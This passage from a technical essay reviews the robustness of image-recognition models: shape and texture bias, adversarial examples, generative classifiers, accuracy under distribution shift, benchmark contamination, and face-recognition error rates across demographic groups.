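Later models generally behave more like people on these tests. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images, and a version of CLIP kept 76%, the same as people. Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A reader's comment on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a shape score of 87% on the original measure for ViT-22B, a very large vision model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that small networks also shift markedly from texture to shape when text guides their training. So the claim that image networks are inherently biased towards texture has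 not held up. The 2018 experiments are still good evidence for the more general claim that changing the training images can change which features a network uses, even with the same architecture.

### Adversarial inputs and non-robust features

Training calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss. An attacker can make an adversarial input by using the same calculation to find how to change each pixel to raise the loss. Other networks often misclassify the same input and may even give the same wrong answer, which suggests that the errors are not random quirks of one network.

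In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, which are faint patterns in images that predict the category but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. Ordinary training does not discourage their use, because they improve accuracy and the loss does not depend on whether a human can see them.

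*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains their main experiment using birds and bicycles. The researchers slightly alter photographs of birds until a trained network classifies them as bicycles, then label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with photographs of bicycles, and train a new network on only the altered photographs. To a person, every label is wrong, yet the new network performs well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Learning from the visible animals and machines would have led it to give the opposite labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns added by the alterations, and those patterns must also help distinguish real birds from real bicycles.

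The experiment shows that such patterns exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that they cause every adversarial error. *Adversarial Spheres*, a study by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, suggests another cause. The researchers trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, which puts its error rate below about one in three million with 95% confidence. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that cut through both spheres in places, so misclassified points existed and an attacker could find them. The data contain no faint patterns like those in photographs. The errors arose because the boundary was slightly wrong in regions that random sampling almost never reaches.

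Both causes may operate in photographs. A common defence, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained networks this way, then attacked them with somewhat larger changes. These changes also altered what people reported seeing, but random changes of the same size did not. This fits the idea that the defence makes networks rely on features that people use too. But adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change the developer included, and a commenter on the essay objects that it treats symptoms.

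### Is the loss function to blame?

Some researchers blame shortcuts more on the loss than on the data. Once a network has learned a good shortcut, most of the pressure to learn anything else disappears. The usual loss, $-\log p$, pulls on the score of the correct category with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that category. If shape is now always right in the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the total pull towards using shape is 500 before training, when $p$ is 0.5 for every photograph. Once the network has learned to predict from the background with 95% confidence, the 950 matching photographs contribute $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ and the 50 conflicting ones contribute $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$. The total has fallen to 95, and half of it comes from photographs that a large network can memorise.

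Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested a different objective. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, a model of what the inputs in each category look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

A model of whole photographs cannot rely on the background alone, so it has to keep learning about the animal. For images, the team used diffusion models, which learn to estimate the noise added to a picture. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise, has the model estimate that noise once for each category, and chooses the category with the smallest error. It repeats this with many samples of noise.

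The comparison of the two approaches used five benchmarks, and every model was trained from scratch. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on a new source of data, on the worst-performing group, or both.

| Task | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type; background misleads) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
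| CelebA (blond hair; gender misleads) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides; new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images; later years, worst region) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments; worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under all five shifts. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the gain was in line with their higher accuracy on familiar data. On CelebA and CivilComments, it was larger than accuracy on familiar data would predict, which researchers call effective robustness. The lead over methods designed to counter shortcuts was sometimes small. The best of those methods reached 68.9% on CelebA.

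The image comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million, though larger ResNets did no better. The text comparison controls for size by using the same architecture and number of parameters. Changing only the objective raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 35.7% to 61.4%, but lowered accuracy on familiar inputs from 91.4% to 79.8%. The team also measured how strongly training examples were still changing the weights. The majority group's influence soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one, as expected from the team's explanation.

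Training from scratch makes the ordinary classifiers look weaker than they usually are in practice. When Alavi started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ordinary training reached 74.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, not far below the generative classifier's 79.4%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but this suggests that pretraining on more varied images can provide much of the new objective's benefit.

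Li and colleagues call the computation needed for classification "impractically high" at present, especially with diffusion models, which need many passes through the network for every category. They also find that the generative method is not always better. In a simulation with linear classifiers, it almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. But when they quadrupled the spread of the intended feature, making it a less consistent guide, the generative method did worse on both familiar and shifted data.

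Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the network and the data fixed and varied the objective gradually, from $\log p(y\mid x)$ at one end to $\log p(x)$ at the other. On six comparisons with people, including the images with conflicting shape and texture, the most human-like network always lay somewhere in between. This might seem to count against generative classifiers, but the generative end of their range uses no labels at all. Adding the two objectives gives

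$$\log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x\mid y) + \log p(y)$$

and the right-hand side is close to what Li and colleagues' classifiers maximise. The match is rough, because Chang Ortega and colleagues rescale the two parts, but the results are more compatible than the title suggests. They also cite a finding that blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the preference for shape seen in generative models, so not all of that preference need come from the objective.

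The loss can't be the whole explanation. Training ResNet-50 on a repainted ImageNet made it favour shape, even though the objective didn't change. And if a shortcut agrees with the label in every training example, a generative classifier has no more evidence than any other classifier about whether the shortcut or the intended feature will still predict the label on new inputs.

### Removing shortcuts by editing images

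No method can identify shortcuts in general from the training data alone, because the same data can fit two causal explanations that differ on which feature is stable. A developer can supply more information by editing the images. If the developer replaces the backgrounds at random and keeps the labels, the background no longer predicts the label.

Removing one shortcut can make a network more vulnerable to another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi derives a condition for this effect, which the log-odds from the cow-and-camel example can illustrate. The shape counts for 2.20 and the background for 2.94. If the photographs also carry a watermark that is right 90% of the time, it too counts for 2.20. In a photograph where only the background misleads, the shape and watermark together outweigh it by about 1.5. If the developer then makes the watermark useless, the background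 outweighs the shape by about 0.7, and the network misclassifies the photograph.

Alavi tested this on composite photographs of birds, again using 95% for the background and 90% for the watermark. An ordinary network was right on 98.9% of familiar images and 66.5% of the worst group. Randomising the background raised accuracy on the worst group to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

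The edits must not change the bird. When the network trained with only background edits, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4% if 5% of the accepted edits had swapped the bird for one of the other class.

Someone also has to think of the right edits. Alavi's program searches for them by using language models to describe how the images a network gets wrong differ from those it gets confidently right. When the program could choose from a library of exact, ready-made edits, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 94.1% on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. When an image generator made the edits, accuracy was 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, where the shortcut is the person's gender, the program identified the shortcut but could not remove it, and worst-group accuracy was 42.8%,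 compared with 44.8% under ordinary training. Alavi attributes this failure to the image editor. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits meant to change a background actually changed it.

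## How far accuracy falls on new images

Researchers measure this kind of failure by testing a recognizer twice, once on held-out images from its usual source and once on images that differ in some chosen way. The two sets should otherwise match. If the second also contains wrong labels or objects that are harder to recognize, a lower score does not show that unfamiliarity was the cause.

### A second ImageNet test set

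In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period and paid online workers, under the original instructions, to pick out the correctly labelled ones. The new set has 10,000 images in the same 1,000 categories.

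Every network did worse on the new images. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When a network only had to include the right answer among its top five guesses, the best network's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

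$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions they came from. The last bracket is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence. The first is the effect of years of tuning on the same test set, which Seldin warns about. If that were the main cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact they tended to lose slightly less. The new accuracy was close to

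$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

so each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. A second experiment, with a collection of small pictures called CIFAR-10, gave the same pattern.

That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the distributions. When the team kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, accuracy almost exactly matched the old scores. The new images were therefore slightly harder, at least for networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

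### Odd angles, damaged pictures and new hospitals

ImageNet mostly shows objects the usual way up and in the usual places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the test set *ObjectNet* by having workers photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. The objects are ordinary, and most are centred and unobstructed. The comparison with ImageNet uses only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories that also occur in ImageNet. Networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance.

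Some of that drop may have come from how the team ran the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the test for giving the networks whole cluttered scenes instead of the part of the picture that contained the object. Taori and colleagues report that a substantial drop remains after allowing for possible labelling problems. People reached about 95%, according to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), but they named the objects present in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one object the label refers to.

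ImageNet-C uses the photographs and labels of the original test set, but with the pixels damaged. It has 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Every damaged picture has an undamaged original, so a difference in accuracy between the two sets can't come from the choice of objects. Damage can have a large effect on accuracy, as it did with D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated photographs.

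WILDS is a collection of datasets from real applications. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in patches of tissue, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. In iWildCam, the task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. FMoW consists of satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. It includes a score for the region of the world where the model performs worst. These shifts are realistic, but many things change at once, so a low score does not show which change caused the errors.

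### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy now falls less on the ImageNet variants than it used to. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision model of the same name that learns from images alone, and compares it with its predecessor DINOv2 and with PE Core, which learns from images and their captions. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet's labels. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives an error score, for which lower is better.

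| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| PE Core | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |

Accuracy now falls by 7 or 8 points on ImageNetV2, compared with nearly 11 for the best network of 2019. The improvement on ObjectNet is much larger, though its scores cover a different set of categories from the ImageNet column.

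Recognizers still lose accuracy on damaged pictures. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large OpenCLIP model scored 84.4% on ImageNet and 67.0% on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, but fell only to 78.3% on ImageNetV2. GPT-4o, a general chat model from 2024, fell from 77.2% to 62.5% on the damaged pictures. On field data, the ordinary classifiers that Li and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025 lost about 17 points on Camelyon17 and 24 on FMoW.

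The leading general models of late 2026 also lose accuracy on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and paper folding. In *AdaLoop* (2026), accuracy fell from 92.6% on the benchmark's familiar version to 80.6% on its shifted version for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. "Familiar" describes the puzzles that the benchmark supplies for training, but none of these models had trained on the benchmark, so the shifted puzzles may simply be harder.

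### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' formula suggests that a network's score on familiar images predicts its score on new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on new ones.

Before plotting, they converted each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which expresses a percentage as a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

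On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line. $R^2$, which is 1 when a line accounts for all the variation, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for FMoW. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved a model along the line but not off it.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this. It limits how much accuracy can fall, but within that limit a model could land anywhere. Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which a line does appear. Suppose the images in each of two categories form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the two clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles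 to whatever direction a linear classifier uses, so that movement hardly matters. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar images should fall to 91.9% after the shift, and one with 84.1% should fall to 75.8%.

In the same model, the line can fail if the familiar images vary more in some directions than in others, because adding equal noise in every direction then changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with equal noise and 0.93 with noise that varied in the same directions as the images.

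On Camelyon17, accuracy on the familiar hospitals has no clear linear relation to accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Heavy random editing of the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it. A new hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from these models' accuracy on the familiar hospitals about which would work on its own slides.

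Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this. Further training of a pretrained model can have a similar effect on some tests. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), training a version of CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.4% to 81.3%, and on ImageNetV2 from 61.9% to 70.6%. But on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of the same categories, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.6%.

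Even where the line fits well, it helps little in choosing between nearly equal models, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network.

### Effective robustness

If models that score higher on familiar images usually score higher on shifted ones too, a new training method can look robust merely because it is more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on shifted images, but its accuracy falls 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first.

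They therefore compare models by their effective robustness, for which they give a formula:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on familiar images, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the trend line through ordinary models. If ordinary models with the same accuracy as $f$ on familiar images score 60% on the shifted set, and $f$ scores 68%, then $f$ has an effective robustness of 8 points.

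Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Methods that helped against artificial damage often did not help with unmodified photographs from new sources. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. Three such models were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the trend on the re-collected and re-photographed test sets, but another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below it.

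High effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. On a test that scores models on the worst frame among similar video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet their accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network trained normally. Adversarial training had reduced their accuracy on familiar images so much that they still scored lower, even though their accuracy dropped less.

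The result also depends on how one draws the trend line. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 77.9% on ImageNetV2 for a model with DINOv3's accuracy on familiar images, so DINOv3's score of 81.4% is 3.5 points above the trend. But DINOv3 is more accurate than any model in the 2019 experiment, so this prediction extrapolates beyond the data. Taori and colleagues fit their lines to log-odds instead of percentages. A log-odds line through AlexNet and the best network of 2019 predicts about 79.7%, which halves DINOv3's advantage.

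### Increasing the shift step by step

Most tests of natural shifts give one score per shift, which does not show whether a model fails in light snow or only in a blizzard. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to increase 14 shifts gradually. Eight are changes of style, such as cartoon, painting or tattoo, and six are conditions such as snow, fog or a sandstorm. For each shift in each of 100 ImageNet categories, they trained a small add-on to the generator that sets the strength of the shift. The add-on stays off during the first quarter of the generating process, when the layout of the picture forms, so the object keeps roughly the same shape as the shift gets stronger.

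Strong settings sometimes destroy the object. The team ran four automatic checks on the images and removed any that failed two. In a study with human viewers, about 1% of the remaining images no longer showed the right category. The final set has 192,168 images at six settings from 0 to 2.5, and the team tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all the shifts, was 91% at setting 0, 85% at 1.5 and 72% at 2.5. A large CLIP model was less accurate than ResNet-50 at setting 0, with 87%, but more accurate at 2.5, with 82%. In the snow shift, more and more pictures are misclassified as the setting rises, whereas many cartoon pictures are suddenly misclassified at around 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a category for comic books and the networks start to predict it.

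Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from images without labels, helps more than additional labelled data. They divide the rise in a model's errors by the rise in AlexNet's. This ratio was 0.93 for a standard transformer network trained on ImageNet's labels, 0.72 with a larger labelled set, and between 0.64 and 0.73 with self-supervised pretraining. But a network of the same size, trained only on ImageNet's labels with a more modern procedure, reached 0.61, so the comparison reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as the effect of labels.

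Generative classifiers do not always lose less accuracy on new images. On snow and cartoon images, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary transformer. Li and colleagues had found the opposite, but several of their benchmarks test resistance to misleading features such as a background. That resistance may not help when the object itself looks different.

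Generated pictures are only a substitute for real ones. A network did better on generated pictures of bad weather than on real photographs of it, probably because the real photographs also differed in sharpness, size and other ways. But training ResNet-50 partly on the generated pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, so they share something with real renditions.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

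An owner who moves a recognizer to a new site usually has plenty of images from there but no labels. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from model outputs on those images. One, called ATC, uses familiar labelled images to choose a confidence threshold, then takes the share of new images above it as the predicted accuracy. Another measures how often pairs of models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when a plot of models' accuracies on familiar and new images forms a line, the agreement rates tend to form a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

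In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

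| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA (worst group) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

Agreement works almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on new ones. On Camelyon17, where they found no such line, agreement tends to rank worse models higher. An owner would need labels to check whether the accuracies lie on a line before relying on agreement. Confidence can also mislead. Networks trained on CelebA label blond men as not blond with high confidence.

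A high value in this table indicates that the models are ranked correctly. The ranking identifies the best available model but does not show whether its accuracy is 90% or 40%, which an owner needs to know when deciding whether to use any model at all.

### Test images in the training data

Models trained on the web may have been trained on the same images that researchers later use to test them. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they forbade any training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around every image. Testers must remove the border, but anyone can search for it to find copies in a training set. Some earlier results had already come into doubt because a popular collection of bird photographs overlapped with ImageNet. A border cannot protect ImageNetV2 in the same way, since its photographs had been on Flickr for years before they became a test.

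A test image in the training data distorts a model's score most when the correct answer is there too. This can happen with models that learn from captions, such as PE Core. DINOv3 learns from images alone, and its final classifier gets its labels from ImageNet, so any ObjectNet photographs in its training data would come without answers. It still scores within about a point of PE Core on ObjectNet. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the recent progress on ObjectNet, although seeing the images without answers could still have helped.

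A model can also benefit from training on other pictures of the same kind, as CLIP did with drawings. That makes it more useful to anyone who has such pictures, but the test then no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar ones. DINOv3 scored 12.6 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, and the scores alone cannot show how much of that gain came from more varied training images. Dünkel and colleagues generated new test pictures, which prevents exact copies in the training data. But their generator learned from existing images, so it mostly produces kinds of pictures that a web-trained model may have been trained on already. Field data recorded after a model's training ended would also rule out exact copies, but someone has to label them before they can be used as a test.

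## Face recognition outside test conditions

NIST runs an ongoing public evaluation of face recognition algorithms submitted by developers around the world. The best algorithms make very few mistakes on good photographs and more on poor ones. Even on good photographs, many algorithms are much more likely to confuse two people from some groups than from others.

### The best systems on good and poor photographs

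In August 2026, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests, including every type of mugshot search. Its lead may be small, because Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps between vendors are narrowing.

In an earlier round, algorithms searched a database of 12 million mugshots. The best one missed 0.12% of the people who were in the database, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification* by Neurotechnology, a developer whose own algorithm missed 0.65%. Both figures apply at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people outside the database return a match.

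Poorer images make the miss rate several times higher. NEC's *NIST Validation* reports two 2022 tests of one algorithm, which ranked first in both. It missed 0.17% of people when the search photograph was a mugshot and 1.20% when it came from a webcam, with a false positive rate of 0.1% in both tests.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports a 2026 result for one-to-one verification on pairs of border-crossing photographs. Iris ID's algorithm rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million. This error rate placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

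Face recognition is less accurate when people do not pose. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 233 of 503 algorithms in an earlier NIST test were more than 99% accurate at matching a carefully posed photograph to a visa photograph. None reached 99% at matching a kiosk photograph to an unposed one in which the face was turned, tilted or partly hidden.

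Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that NIST's images are too clean to predict results on a rainy street or in a crowded stadium. Webcam pictures from service desks make up 14% of the dataset they discuss, and most of the rest are mugshots. NIST has other sets, but two of the harder ones are photographs from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travellers (NIST, 2021), where people have a reason to face the camera.

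### Damaged pictures and altered faces

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of conditions by altering existing photographs. They applied 20 kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and noise, and 10 changes to the face itself, such as ageing or glasses, each at five strengths. They ran 19 openly available models and three commercial services on altered versions of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the benchmark on which DeepFace scored 97.35%.

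The table shows two of the open models, AdaFace and TopoFR, and all three services. Each figure is the share of pairs answered correctly, averaged over the five strengths.

| Condition | AdaFace | TopoFR | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Changed brightness | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Snow | 98.8% | 96.8% | 75.5% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
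| Face partly covered | 98.4% | 98.1% | 58.8% | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.7% | 82.2% | 10.0% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| All 20 kinds of damage | 95.2% | 92.5% | 64.3% | 69.7% | 78.6% |

The services score far worse, mostly because they often failed to detect a face, which the table counts as an error. Tencent's service rejected 49% of the pairs with Gaussian noise but was right on 96% of those it accepted. A rejection matters less at a door, where the person can try again, than in a search for a wanted person, who would be missed.

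The comparison is also unfair to the services. Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces for the open models before damaging the pictures, while the services had to detect faces in the damaged pictures. The services' low scores therefore suggest that detection, the first step in recognition, can fail before the face is embedded.

Accuracy on undamaged pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on damaged ones. TopoFR and AdaFace were almost equal on the originals but nearly three percentage points apart on the damaged versions. ArcFace, an older model, scored 99.5% on the originals, slightly below both, and 95.2% on the damaged versions, almost matching AdaFace.

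Changes to the face had less effect. Averaged over all ten changes, the open models scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, and the models that did best on the originals generally did best on the altered faces too. AdaFace was right on 99.7% of pairs with added make-up, 99.3% with added glasses or a fringe, and 96.6% with artificial ageing. Kang and colleagues conclude that models perform well with accessories but are vulnerable to ageing.

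The figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The same image-editing method produced the ageing, the changes of expression and the turned heads, and each lowered accuracy by about the same amount. AdaFace's accuracy fell to 96.7% even when the edit only opened the person's eyes. Ageing can hardly have caused that drop, so the editing itself probably accounts for much of the loss. Pairs of real photographs taken decades apart would be a better test of ageing.

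Programs that restore damaged images improved recognition of noisy images but worsened it under some other conditions. GPT-4o-mini, a general chat model, was right on 98.98% of the damaged pairs it was given, while two open models of the same type did about as well as guessing. All the percentages from this test are multiples of 1/98, so the test may have used as few as 98 pairs.

Surgical masks reduce accuracy more than glasses do. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, tested six training methods on the same photographs with and without artificial masks. The masks lowered average accuracy from 96.1% to 89.5%. Deliberate disguise is a different problem, because the wearer may want to avoid recognition or to pass for someone else. Kang and colleagues made five physical face coverings from various materials and found that the effect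 of image damage varied with the material and differed from its effect on real faces. They suggest using that difference to detect disguises.

### When the test contains people from the training data

A benchmark can only measure how well a face recognizer works on new people if those people are absent from the recognizer's training data. Taigman and colleagues checked this for DeepFace, but later researchers often skipped the check when they paired training and test sets that different groups had collected from the web.

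Wu and colleagues looked for overlap between Labeled Faces in the Wild and MS1MV2, a popular training set of celebrity photographs. For each of the 12,000 benchmark images, a program picked the two most similar training images, and people then judged whether each pair showed the same person. They found 2,009 of the benchmark's identities, or 47%, in the training set. Only 384 benchmark images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a search for copied pictures would have missed most of the overlap.

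To measure the effect, the team trained each of the six methods on two versions of MS1MV2, one with the shared people and one without them. They removed randomly chosen other people from the first version to keep the sizes similar. Average accuracy on the original benchmark was 99.8% with or without the shared people. Including them raised average accuracy by 0.6 points on the masked faces and by 1.0 points on pictures with adversarial noise.

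Part of this gain may come from correcting a labelling fault. In the version with the shared people, the team had also merged folders that split one person, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, into several. When they left the fault in place, four of the six methods did slightly worse with the shared people than without them, on average over the original benchmark and its versions for pose and age. Wu and colleagues are right that researchers should keep the identities separate, especially since the six methods differed by less than 0.2 points on average on standard benchmarks. But an effect of this size can explain very little of the difference between benchmark scores and results on the street.

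### Error rates for different groups of people

Much of the public debate about demographic gaps goes back to Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a classification task with two categories, and its error rates do not apply to matching identities. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, says that news coverage often confuses face analysis with face recognition.

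For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST reported that most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups.

The industry replied that the differences were small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example from NIST's results in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and, calculated from the ratios it gives, 0.01% for white men. The association adds that the weakest algorithms are less likely to end up in products.

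That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but NIST points out that small rates add up in a database search. By the formula from the first section, at a false match rate of 0.01%, searching a database of 1,000 white men for another white man who is not enrolled has a 9.5% chance of returning a false match. For a Black woman and 1,000 other Black women, the chance is 63%.

In NIST's latest figures, the gaps between demographic groups are still very large for some algorithms. For its one-to-many test, NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people from four regions, using high-quality photographs like those in visa applications. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more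 than three times that of East European women.

The number of people enrolled from each group explains part of the 200-fold gap. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to match a stranger. Dividing each rate by group size, as NIST does to estimate the underlying false match rate, reduces the gap to about 60-fold.

Error rates also vary with age. In a one-to-one test of an algorithm from the developer Innovatrics, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The threshold was meant to give an overall rate of three in 100,000. Biometric Update lists Innovatrics among the developers with the most accurate submissions, so a buyer can't assume that a low overall error rate holds for every group.

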